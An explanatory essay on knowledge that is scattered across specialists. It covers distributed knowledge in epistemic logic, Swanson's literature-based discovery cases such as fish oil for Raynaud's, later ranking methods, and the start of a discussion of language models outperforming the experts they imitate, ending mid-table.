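# Knowledge that humanity holds collectively but no single expert holds

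## What does it mean for humanity to know something that no one person knows?

Collective knowledge is what a group of people knows between them. Most of it is divided among specialists. A surgeon knows one part, a metallurgist knows another, and anyone who needs either part can ask. But sometimes a claim follows from facts that different people know, and none of them has inferred it. It is then much less clear that anybody knows the claim. Economists, logicians and information scientists have all studied such cases, mostly with little reference to each other's work. The question now arises for artificial intelligence too, because companies train single systems on text from nearly every field.

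Take an invented example. A pharmacologist has shown that a drug, A, lowers the level of a protein, B, in the blood. A neurologist in another country has shown that high levels of B cause a disease, C. Both have published. The pharmacologist has never read a paper on the disease, the neurologist has never heard of the drug, and nobody else happens to have read the two papers together. Anyone who did would quickly suspect that A may help against C. So far nobody has. (The example is tidy, but Don Swanson, an information scientist, found a real case of much this shape in the 1980s, about fish oil.)

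The sentence "humanity knows it" could mean at least four things, and they are easy to run together:

- Some expert knows the fact. The pharmacologist knows that A lowers B, and the rest of us can look it up or ask.
- Humanity knows the sum of many specialties. No one has learned all of medicine, let alone all of medicine and all of engineering, but each piece has somebody who knows it. A large enough encyclopedia could hold the lot.
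- The claim is an unnoticed connection: it follows from, or is strongly suggested by, findings already known to different people, but nobody has drawn it. That A may help against C is a claim of this kind.
- The claim needs a new concept, an idea that nobody can get by joining existing findings and that existing vocabulary does not name. Entropy, when Rudolf Clausius named it in 1865, is a plausible example, though one could argue about how much of it was already there in earlier work on heat engines.

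Strictly speaking, a new concept is one that humanity does not yet have, so it belongs on the list only as a contrast. The contrast matters because people often praise a discovery as a new concept when it is a new connection, or the reverse. The following sections are mainly about unnoticed connections, and about new concepts where the border between the two is disputed.

### Distributed knowledge

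Logicians have a precise notion that is close to the unnoticed connection. It comes from epistemic logic, in which a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation that her information doesn't rule out. Someone walking through San Francisco in the sun, with no news from London, knows that it is sunny in San Francisco. She doesn't know whether it is sunny in London, because it rains there in some of the situations she can't rule out and not in others.

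A statement is distributed knowledge in a group G if it is true in every situation that all members of G still consider possible. If any one member can exclude a situation, the group can too. In symbols, let Kᵢ(s) be the set of situations that member i considers possible when the real situation is s. Then a statement φ is distributed knowledge in G at s exactly if φ is true in every situation in the intersection of the sets Kᵢ(s). *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of the standard textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and colleagues, gives this definition.

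In the example of the pharmacologist and the neurologist, there are four possibilities, because A may or may not lower B, and high B may or may not cause C.

| Situation | Does A lower B? | Does high B cause C? | Pharmacologist | Neurologist | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | possible | possible | possible |
| 2 | yes | no | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| 3 | no | yes | ruled out | possible | ruled out |
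| 4 | no | no | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Each specialist is left with two possible situations. The pharmacologist cannot rule out situation 2 because she knows nothing about the disease, and the neurologist cannot rule out situation 3 because he knows nothing about the drug. When they pool what they know, only situation 1 remains. "A lowers B, and high B causes C" is therefore distributed knowledge between them, although neither knows it alone.

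Pooling has added no information, because every situation that the pair excludes had already been excluded by one of them. But neither alone had the short list of situations that remain when both sets of exclusions apply. *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that distributed knowledge is more than the union of what each person knows. The union contains only "A lowers B" and "high B causes C", which is the sum of specialties from the list above. Distributed knowledge also includes whatever follows from the two together.

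These two facts do not give the pair distributed knowledge that A helps against C. Adding "A helps against C" as a third fact doubles the number of possible situations to eight. After the specialists pool what they know, two remain: in both, A lowers B and high B causes C, but A helps in only one. Neither specialist knows anything that rules out the other. The drug might lower B by too little to matter, or do harm by some other route, or the damage from B might be irreversible by the time a doctor can diagnose the disease. If somebody in the group knew that none of these was true, the conclusion would follow strictly. Otherwise the group has distributed knowledge of the premises, and the conclusion is a good hypothesis. Most unnoticed connections in the empirical sciences are probably like this, so the description of them above includes claims that the findings strongly suggest but do not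 prove.

### Two stronger kinds of group knowledge

Common knowledge is at the opposite end of the scale from distributed knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The state in which everyone knows the fact lies between the two. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, uses traffic lights to show how this middle state differs from common knowledge. Even if every driver knows that red means stop, a driver will not feel safe unless she also knows that the others know it, since a driver who didn't might run a red light.

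The difference between a fact that everyone knows and one that is common knowledge affects what people can work out. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but Alice can't be sure that Bob knows it. Her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob sees no mud. Now their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy. Each already knew this, but his announcement makes it common knowledge. He then asks whether either of them can tell if their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Alice can now reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen that and said yes. So she must be muddy, and Bob can work out the same about himself. If their father had asked his question without making the announcement, neither could have worked this out, however many times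 he asked.

Each of these states implies the weaker ones. If something is common knowledge in a group, everyone in it knows it. If everyone knows it, somebody does, and if even one member knows it, it is distributed knowledge, since pooling knowledge can only shorten her list of possible situations. The reverse implications do not hold in general. The textbook uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of common knowledge as what "any fool" knows, and contrasts it with what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. Only the wise man would know of connections that no member has noticed, and usually no such person has existed.

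### Where the definition fits badly

The formal notion helps show what kind of thing an unnoticed connection is, but it differs from the ordinary sense of "know" in ways that matter for the rest of the subject.

One of them is the assumption that people see every consequence of what they know. On the possible-worlds picture, a person who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory also knows all its theorems, because the theorems are true in every situation that she considers possible. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Jaakko Hintikka, who wrote the first book on epistemic logic in 1962, already saw that real people are not like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) quotes his observation that someone who knows that p "may fail to see that p entails q". A common solution distinguishes implicit knowledge, which is everything that follows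 from a person's information, from explicit knowledge, which also requires her to be aware of the statement. In those terms, a group knows an unnoticed connection implicitly, but none of its members knows it explicitly. It also follows that one person can know both halves and still miss the connection. A researcher who read the two papers ten years apart, and never thought of one while reading the other, is in practice in the same position as the pharmacologist and the neurologist.

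Another difficulty is that epistemic logic treats knowledge as true by definition. If the pharmacologist knows that A lowers B, then A does lower B. Published findings, however, can be false. If one of two papers is wrong, combining them can lead to a false conclusion through valid reasoning, and if they contradict each other, no possible situation is consistent with both. Someone who combines the literature is combining claims rather than knowledge, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker claim.

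The standard logical model doesn't account for new concepts. The logician begins with a fixed set of basic statements, such as "A lowers B", and builds every situation from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this approach leaves out learning that introduces new basic statements. However much the members of a group pool, they can only rule out situations that the existing vocabulary describes. In theory, this separates the last two cases on the list fairly cleanly, because noticing a connection rules out some situations, while a new concept changes the statements from which situations are built.

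Logicians also disagree about what pooling involves. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares twelve definitions, which differ over how much people share, in what order, and whether everyone or only one of them has to learn the result. The main divide is over whether the form of sharing matters. Under the more popular approach, set out above, it makes no difference how people combine their information. The rival "full communication" approach counts only what follows from statements that members know and can express in the logic's own language. Anything that counts as distributed knowledge under the second approach also counts under the first, but the reverse is not always true, because two people may each be able to rule out a situation that neither can describe to the other. The stricter standard seems closer to the truth for knowledge that reaches other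 people through print.

### Why knowledge gets scattered

The classic account of why pooling knowledge is difficult comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central planning on the ground that the knowledge a planner would need exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals. No single person has or could have all of it. He meant knowledge of what he called the particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is leaving half empty. His solution was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing, or needing to know, whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

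Hayek conceded that for scientific knowledge "a body of suitably chosen experts" might well command the best that is available, and science is where most of the interesting unnoticed connections are. Still, his argument bears on science in a way he did not pursue. Prices let people act on knowledge that nobody has gathered in one place, but scientific findings have no such prices. When the neurologist shows that high B causes C, the pharmacologist sees no price change that would let her know her work on B has become more valuable.

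The concession has become harder to accept as science has grown. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. Each generation has to learn its way there, and there is more to learn as knowledge grows. People can respond by studying longer, which leaves less of their lives for new work, or by narrowing what they study, which leaves them more dependent on others. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009, Jones (2008) looked for both responses in the records of 2.1 million United States patents from 1975 to 1999.

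Jones found that the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, an increase of 35%, with increases in each of 36 technological categories. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors also became more specialised, as those who worked alone switched technological fields between patents less and less often.

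He also compared fields, using the size of the tree of earlier patents that each patent builds on as a rough measure of how much knowledge it depends on. In fields with more underlying knowledge, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but the age at first invention was nearly the same everywhere. Jones's explanation is that people choosing a career avoid fields that demand much longer training for the same income, so the length of training evens out across fields, and people specialise more narrowly where there is more to know.

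The evidence has weak points. Patents record inventions, and much science never leads to one. Jones found birth dates through a public website for about 56,000 inventors, who are not a random sample, though he reports that the trends in teamwork and specialisation also hold within that group. Teams might also grow for reasons unrelated to the burden of knowledge, such as changes in who gets credit. But it would be an odd coincidence if larger teams, later starts and narrower specialisation had nothing in common, and there are similar signs outside patents. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that close to 18% of the lead researchers on grants from the US National Institutes of Health were aged 36 or under in 1980, and about 3% in 2010. The paper names specialisation as a very likely cause, though presumably it is not the only one.

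Teamwork solves some of these problems. Jones describes how Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the microprocessor in outline without knowing how to turn the design into a working chip. By one account, probably only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, knew how to take the next step, and he joined them. But a team like that forms because somebody can see which piece is missing, and the pharmacologist in the example thinks her result is complete. The same thing can happen between any two specialties, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of specialties. Ten specialties make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

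Researchers also cannot simply read more. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers split their time between advancing knowledge and catching up with what others have done. In the version where they are well informed about each other's progress, the speed at which the community advances grows with the square root of its size. Four times as many researchers advance twice as fast, so each contributes half as much. This happens because a larger community moves the frontier faster, and its members have to stop more often to catch up. The result comes from a simplified model, not a measurement, although the paper also cites Chu and Evans, who found slower progress per person in fields with more researchers.

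Differences in vocabulary are another obstacle. Specialists name things for their own purposes, so the same protein may go by a chemical name in one literature and by the name of a clinical marker in another. A neurologist who searches for the marker will not find the pharmacologist's papers, however much time he has. Unlike the other obstacles, this one has little to do with volume, and it can separate two small literatures as thoroughly as two large ones.

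### What nobody has written down

The findings discussed so far have at least been put into words, but much of what people know never is. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and its main examples are skills. Polanyi could ride a bicycle and swim, but he could not say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Laboratory work relies on a lot of this knowledge, so an experiment can be hard to repeat from its published description alone. Hayek's circumstances of time and place also mostly go unwritten, but because they change too quickly to be worth writing down. A shipper could say which ship is half empty, but the ship would have sailed by the time anyone read it.

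People collectively know more than their libraries contain, so a system that learns only from text starts with less than humanity knows. It may pick up some tacit knowledge indirectly, from the traces that skilled people leave in their writing, but it is hard to say how much.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that its developers have trained to predict text. In training, a program gives the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next word or piece of a word with the one that actually comes next, and changes the values slightly to make the right prediction more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and to reason. Training matters here because the same set of values changes in response to both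 the pharmacologist's paper and the neurologist's. No person has read nearly as much of what people have published. Training on both papers does not guarantee that the model connects them, and experiments are needed to find out whether models do.

Developers and researchers can look for such a connection in a model's written reasoning and in its internal computation. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. If a model joins the two findings there, anyone can read the step where it happens. But much of the network's computation never appears as text. The network processes its input in a series of stages called layers, and the list of numbers it computes at one layer for a given input is called an activation. A link between A and C might in principle be present in the activations without the model ever writing it down. Finding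 it there would fall to researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, who try to establish what the activations stand for and how the network uses them.

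## Can published findings contain a discovery that nobody has noticed?

Don Swanson, who worked at the University of Chicago, argued that published findings can contain a discovery nobody has noticed, and he gave an example. He published an article on the idea, "Undiscovered Public Knowledge", in 1986. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge: a Ten-Year Update* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) explains that public knowledge can go unnoticed because science has split into more pairs of specialties than researchers can compare.

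Swanson called two literatures complementary if combining them yields something useful that neither yields alone. He called them noninteractive if neither cites the other and other papers seldom or never cite them together. When both conditions hold, perhaps nobody has read the two literatures together, and so nobody knows what they jointly imply.

Published findings may contain a discovery that nobody has noticed, but Swanson and Smalheiser concede that there is no way to find out, because somebody may have had the idea and never published it. Their claim is about the printed record, so anyone can check it by searching for a paper that already draws the conclusion. A search that finds no such paper supports only the claim that nobody has published the conclusion, which is weaker than the claim that nobody has noticed it. Swanson and Smalheiser borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper the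 view that written knowledge exists independently of people, who can explore it and may find things in it that no living person knew. On this view, a connection between two papers exists even if everyone who wrote them is dead. Epistemic logic starts instead from the assumption that knowledge always belongs to somebody.

Swanson's best-known cases of undiscovered public knowledge are missing links between two literatures. In an overview for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues also include papers in obscure journals that no one alive has read, and hypotheses in one paper that happen to be tested in another without anyone connecting the two.

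### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, the small arteries of the fingers spasm, typically in the cold, and the fingers turn white and numb. Doctors call it primary when it occurs alone and secondary when it accompanies another disease, such as scleroderma.

Swanson began with the disease. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, he found a few reports in the Raynaud's literature that patients' blood was unusually viscous and that their red cells were less able to change shape. This suggested that research on blood might be worth searching. He looked there for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil lowered blood viscosity and made red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a third link, platelet aggregation, which is the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot. Blood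 viscosity, red cell flexibility and platelet aggregation are bridging terms, the shared items B that link A to C.

| Bridging term (B) | In the Raynaud's literature (C) | In the fish oil literature (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity | abnormally high in patients | fish oil lowers it |
| Flexibility of red cells | reduced in patients | fish oil increases it |
| Platelet aggregation | high in patients | fish oil lowers it |
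| Reaction of blood vessels | arteries go into spasm | fish oil leads to vascular changes that might help |

Thick blood with stiff cells flows badly through a narrowed artery, so the hypothesis was that dietary fish oil might benefit people with Raynaud's. With several bridging terms, the hypothesis can still hold if one turns out to be irrelevant. But the terms are not fully independent, since most concern how easily blood flows.

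Swanson's *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987) then examined how separate the two bodies of work were. It compared 25 articles central to the claim that fish oil causes these changes in the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. No citations or other bibliographic clues linked the two groups, so a researcher who followed the references in either one would not have reached the other.

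The idea that a fatty acid in a capsule might help patients with Raynaud's was already in print, however. In 1985 Belch, Shaw and colleagues reported a double-blind study of evening primrose oil in 21 patients, in *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*. Doctors had treated Raynaud's with prostaglandin E1, which is unstable and has to go into a vein, and the researchers hoped that the oil would supply a fatty acid from which the body could make its own. Somebody who knew of that study could have moved on to fish oil without considering blood viscosity. Swanson's claim still holds, since it was about fish oil and what the two literatures implied, but his inference was a smaller step than the bare story suggests.

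### The trial

A clinical test soon followed. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah randomly assigned 32 patients with primary or secondary Raynaud's to fish oil or an olive oil placebo. Each patient took 12 capsules a day, which in the fish oil group supplied 3.96 grams of eicosapentaenoic acid and 2.64 grams of docosahexaenoic acid, the two main fatty acids in fish oil. Neither patients nor assessors knew who was taking which oil. For the last five weeks of the 17-week trial, everyone took olive oil. At the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks, the researchers put patients' hands in water baths as cold as 10°C and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger.

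After six weeks, the median time before an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish oil group (p = 0.04; chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time). Patients with primary Raynaud's benefited most. In 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack at the 6-week or 12-week visit, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Blood pressure in the fingers, measured in the coldest bath, was also higher with fish oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's showed no such benefit.

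This evidence is encouraging but slight. The increase from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes compares the fish oil group with its own starting point. The reported p-value for the comparison of 5 in 11 with 1 in 9 is 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small counts, gives about 0.16, so the researchers must have used a less demanding test. One or two patients responding differently would have changed the result. Fish oil also did not help everyone whom Swanson's hypothesis covered.

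Swanson heard of the result early, from a summary that the researchers published in 1988. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (Swanson, 1989), a letter to the journal that had carried his own study, presented the result as support for his general thesis. That seems fair, within limits. The trial's abstract does not mention Swanson, and it gives a different reason for trying fish oil, which is that its fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond when tissue is short of blood. Whether or not the researchers knew his paper, the trial helps test his hypothesis but does not show that medicine needed a librarian's method to find it.

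Fish oil has not since become a well-established treatment for Raynaud's. University of Michigan Health's *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, a guide for patients, gives it two stars out of three, which means that the evidence is contradictory, insufficient or preliminary, or that it suggests a minimal benefit. The guide describes a trial with the same dose and the same 5 patients out of 11. A patient guide can't replace a review of the research, but fish oil is probably best described as a plausible treatment with little evidence to support it.

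### Magnesium and migraine

More evidence supports Swanson's second case. In 1988 he identified eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One involves spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit this wave, which researchers suspected of playing a part in migraine. Another involves epilepsy. Scientists had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and other work had associated epilepsy with migraine. Others involve substance P, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, and the reactivity of blood vessels.

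Swanson, Smalheiser and Torvik report in *Ranking Indirect Connections in Literature-Based Discovery* that Swanson had analysed 65 articles on migraine and 63 on magnesium. No article contained both halves of any of the eleven arguments, and no article with one half cited an article with the other. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than a dozen groups of medical researchers had reported that migraine patients had low magnesium or responded well to supplements.

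That is a much better record than fish oil has, but it doesn't settle whether magnesium prevents migraine. Reports of low magnesium do not prove that supplements work, and groups that found nothing may have been less likely to publish. Thirty years after Swanson's paper, the systematic review *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018) was still examining whether the evidence supports giving magnesium to prevent migraine.

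The case also shows how hard it is to establish that a connection is unnoticed. Swanson and his colleagues acknowledge that a few articles on a direct relation between magnesium and migraine had appeared before 1988, so at least some people had already connected the two, and few had paid attention. Swanson returned to the problem late in life in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), an unfinished paper that includes magnesium and migraine among its examples. He argues that finding published hypotheses that everyone has ignored may be as valuable as finding new ones. Whether an idea is new or forgotten makes no difference to a patient, but it matters to the question of what humanity knows, because somebody once drew the forgotten conclusion and it failed to spread.

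Besides suggesting a new treatment, an unnoticed connection can reveal a possible harm or a possible explanation for something doctors already suspect. There was already evidence that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser later found an indirect connection suggesting that it might also worsen patients' thinking. Apparently nobody had reported this, and they alerted neuroscientists. Earlier studies had also associated oestrogen with a lower incidence of Alzheimer's. The pair looked for possible explanations and suggested its antioxidant activity.

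### The method as an algorithm

Swanson found the fish oil connection by reading. He and Smalheiser then turned his procedure into software called Arrowsmith. Comparing bodies of papers to find unnoticed connections became a field called literature-based discovery, which has two forms.

In the closed form, the user already suspects that A and C are related and wants to know what might link them:

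1. Search a database of papers for A and, separately, for C. If many papers discuss the two together, stop, because the connection is not unnoticed.
2. List every word or phrase that occurs in the titles of both sets.
3. Delete words on a stoplist, a list of terms too general to be of use.
4. For each remaining term B, show the titles that contain A and B beside those that contain B and C.
5. Have an expert read the promising papers and judge whether they make an argument.

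In the open form, the user has only one end, A, and wants to find the other:

1. Collect the papers on A and extract the terms B that they discuss.
2. For each B, collect its papers and extract the terms C that they discuss.
3. Delete every C that already occurs in papers on A.
4. Rank the rest, for instance by how many different Bs lead to each, and have an expert read from the top.

(The letters can be swapped. A doctor would usually start from a disease and look for a substance, as Swanson did with Raynaud's.)

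The closed form is also useful when the middle term is itself the goal. To help defend against biological weapons, Swanson, Smalheiser and a colleague searched for viruses whose virulence and stability researchers had studied separately. They wanted a list of viruses that had both properties, and were not interested in how virulence and stability were related.

Steps 1 to 4 are mechanical, and most of the difficulty is in step 5. When Swanson and colleagues reran the magnesium and migraine search with Arrowsmith, it produced 1,410 shared terms. Only 43 of them, about 3%, corresponded to the eleven known connections, even though the pair was already known to be a good one. Many of the other terms are misleading because the two sets of papers use the same word differently. For example, "ischemia", a shortage of blood supply, might refer to the heart in the magnesium papers and to the brain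 in the migraine papers, in which case it doesn't connect the two.

To deal with this, Swanson and colleagues used the subject headings that librarians assign to each paper in the Medline database. Suppose that a term B occurs in n₁ titles on magnesium and n₂ titles on migraine, and that the two groups of papers have h subject headings in common. The term's weight is

100 × h / (n₁ × n₂).

If a term occurs in 2 magnesium titles and 3 migraine titles, and the papers share 3 headings, its weight is 100 × 3 / (2 × 3) = 50. A high weight suggests that both groups of papers use the term in the same context. Keeping only terms with a weight of at least 1 cut the list from 1,410 to 466 but retained an average of 88% of the useful terms for each connection. The share of useful terms rose from 3% to roughly 8%.

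They also searched for neutral words to collect pairs of literatures with no particular subject. Unexpectedly, these pairs shared about three times as many terms as the magnesium and migraine literatures did, probably because papers on one subject use a limited vocabulary, while a random collection uses words from many subjects. A long list of shared terms is therefore no sign that combining two literatures would reveal anything new.

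### Why there are so many false leads

The open form is especially hard because there are so many possible connections. The figures here are invented, but the size of the problem doesn't depend much on their exact values. Suppose the scientific literature contains 100,000 concepts, which form about 5 billion pairs, and 5,000 of those pairs, or one in a million, are valuable connections that nobody has noticed. A very good filter might pass 90% of the valuable pairs and only one in 10,000 of the others.

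| | Valuable pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In the literature | 5,000 | about 5,000,000,000 |
| Passed by the filter | 4,500 | about 500,000 |

Roughly 504,500 pairs pass the filter, and 4,500 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, are valuable. An expert who needed an hour for each pair would take around 280 working years to check them all. For half of the pairs that pass to be valuable, the filter would have to pass only about one in 1.1 million worthless pairs. Doctors face the same base-rate problem when screening for rare diseases, where most positive results from an accurate test can still be false.

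The search is less hopeless for someone with a particular question. On the same figures, a researcher who cares about a single disease starts with 100,000 pairs, and the filter leaves about ten false leads, which she could check in a day or two. But each concept has an average of only 0.1 valuable pairs, so she will most likely find nothing. The numbers are invented, but they may explain why Arrowsmith was designed to start from a user's question, and why such a user might try it once and give up.

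Longer chains produce many more hypotheses to check. In their letter about the fish oil study, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Small and Garfield (1989) suggested that Swanson's model of one bridging term was too narrow. Perhaps fish oil affects one property of blood, that property affects another, and only the second affects Raynaud's. They pointed to research on AIDS and on the human T-cell leukaemia virus. The two literatures were several citation links apart in one year and merged once scientists had found the causal connection. Small and Garfield accepted that longer paths would multiply the hypotheses, but thought the diversity might be a good thing. Suppose every concept has 100 neighbours. A chain with one bridging term can then reach up to 10,000 endpoints, and a chain with two can reach up to a million.

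A useful lead must also be one that specialists wouldn't easily think of themselves. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19. Similar steroids are quite likely to help too, but no specialist needs software to think of that. Hypotheses further from what people already believe are more interesting but, other things being equal, less likely to be true, so a filter that selects for probability will tend to return obvious ones.

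### From shared words to the position of scientists

In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published a way of ranking candidates without an explicit list of bridging terms. They used word embeddings, in which a program represents each word by a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. They trained the program on millions of materials science abstracts, without separately giving it the periodic table or any other chemical knowledge.

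The researchers then ranked materials by how close their numbers were to those of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. A material could rank high even if no abstract had mentioned it together with that word, because it appeared in contexts similar to those of known thermoelectrics. Thousands of small similarities between contexts took the place of a single bridging term. To test the method, the researchers trained it only on abstracts from before a given year and checked which materials scientists went on to study as thermoelectrics. Unstudied materials among the top 50 were on average about eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years.

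A random material is a low standard of comparison, since most specialists could probably do better than chance too. Another problem is that the test counts a material as a success if scientists later studied it, and what they study depends on where they work as well as on the material's properties.

Jamshid Sourati and James Evans used this in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). They built a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it discusses, and simulated random walks through it. A walk might go from thermoelectricity to a researcher who has published on it, then to a material she has also published on. If many walks from a property reach a material, some scientist is well placed to connect the two. Adding this information improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over models that used only the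 content of papers.

Some connections will remain unmade because nobody works near both halves. Sourati and Evans therefore reversed their aim and searched for hypotheses that looked promising on their content but that the walks seldom reached. They called these hypotheses "alien". They are perhaps the closest thing in the field to a map of what humanity is failing to notice. They are also the hardest to check, because they were chosen as ones that nobody is about to test. Sourati and Evans relied on theoretical calculations of how good the candidates were, which is reasonable for ranking them but doesn't establish that they work.

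### How to tell whether a system works

For a long time, the usual test of a new method was whether it could find what Swanson had found. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward Discovery Support Systems*, reported that word statistics computed from complete Medline records had reproduced the link between Raynaud's and fish oil. A method can pass this test even if it ranks the link far down its list. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes an open search that started from Raynaud's and used papers from before 1986. With all 1,852 bridging terms, fish oil came 141st or 128th among the candidates, depending on the ranking rule. After a classifier and a filter for types of concept had cut the bridging terms to 47, it rose to 80th or 45th. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports worse results. Ranking by the number of shared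 relationships put fish oil 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th on the list for migraine, and the extended mutual information measure ranked both even lower.

The same paper argues that replicating Swanson's discoveries is a poor test anyway. It presumes that he found his connections in the "correct" way and treats them as products of an open search, which in the paper's view they were not. One could add that nobody knows how many of the candidates ranked above fish oil are also good. Unexamined candidates count as mistakes, so a system that found forty better treatments would score lower than one that found none. Because there are only a few famous cases to test against, developers can also adjust their methods until they get the expected answer.

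Tshitoyan's group trained on older papers and checked the predictions against newer ones. This method gives many more test cases and does not depend on Swanson's work, but it has the bias that Sourati and Evans exploited. It rewards a system for predicting what scientists will soon do and penalises it for proposing a true connection that they will not notice for another thirty years, which is nearly the opposite of what a test for finding unnoticed connections should do.

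Use by scientists would be another kind of evidence, but scientists have made little use of literature-based discovery. Smalheiser and colleagues found 1,928 publications from 1989 to 2021 with the keyword "literature-based discovery", but estimated that the field's main research groups had published about 25 specific hypotheses. Some of those have since passed experimental tests. Independent biologists have occasionally used Arrowsmith for their own problems. Smalheiser and colleagues attribute the limited use to the difficulty of the task, tools that show too many candidates with too little explanation, and researchers in the field presenting their work mostly to each other. Medical students also do not learn to search systematically for hypotheses.

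Language models could remove some of these obstacles. Earlier programs mostly matched words or subject headings, but a language model can detect when two papers use different names for the same protein, or when one reports an increase and the other a decrease. Researchers now use these models to extract claims from papers, propose hypotheses from them, and write out the reasons for each hypothesis so that a specialist can judge it. Smalheiser and colleagues describe how neural networks proposed existing drugs for COVID-19 without reasons that a doctor could easily follow. They suggest that an older technique, a closed search between the drug and the disease, could supply those reasons.

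But language models make the traditional test almost useless. Their training text now includes Swanson's papers and the many later papers that retell the fish oil story in their introductions, so a model that proposes fish oil for Raynaud's may just be repeating them. Controlled experiments are needed to find out whether a model can combine two facts from separate texts when no text it was trained on combines them. A more convincing test is to record a system's predictions in advance, using only claims that appear nowhere in its training text, and have laboratories check a sample that includes some it ranked low. This costs far more than counting matches in a database, and it can be slow. A clinical trial of just one supplement in 32 patients took 17 weeks.

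## How can a model trained on experts' writing outdo every one of them?

A language model learns to imitate people by predicting what they have written. Imitators sometimes outperform the best of the people they imitate, although one might expect them to do no better. In several known cases, the reason is something other than combining scattered facts.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the phenomenon a name and a definition. Suppose that k experts produced the training data, and that each possible answer to a question earns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Fix a distribution of test questions, and let R stand for the average reward over them. A trained model m achieves transcendence if

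R(m) > max(R(e₁), R(e₂), …, R(eₖ)),

where e₁ to eₖ are the experts. The model needs the best average, but it need not be the best at anything in particular. On a test of law and medicine, it could lose to the lawyer on every legal question and to the doctor on every medical one and still come first overall. The definition also compares the model with individuals and never with the group. If the lawyer and the doctor sat the test together, they might well beat it.

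### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill fairly precisely. They used about a billion games from Lichess, an online chess server, to train small networks to predict the game records character by character. The networks had the same general design as current language models but only 50 million adjustable values. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

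The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The two successes depended on a setting called temperature. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a program then picks one. At temperature 1, the program picks in proportion to the probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely options, and close to zero the program almost always picks the most likely one. The networks reached 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

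There is a simple proof that they could not have managed it at temperature 1 if every expert had contributed equally to every kind of position. A perfect imitator would then give each expert's answers equally often. Its score would be the average of their scores, and an average cannot exceed the highest number in it. An invented position shows what changes at low temperature:

| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Perfect imitator |
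|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Blunder X | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Blunder Y | 0% | 60% | 30% |

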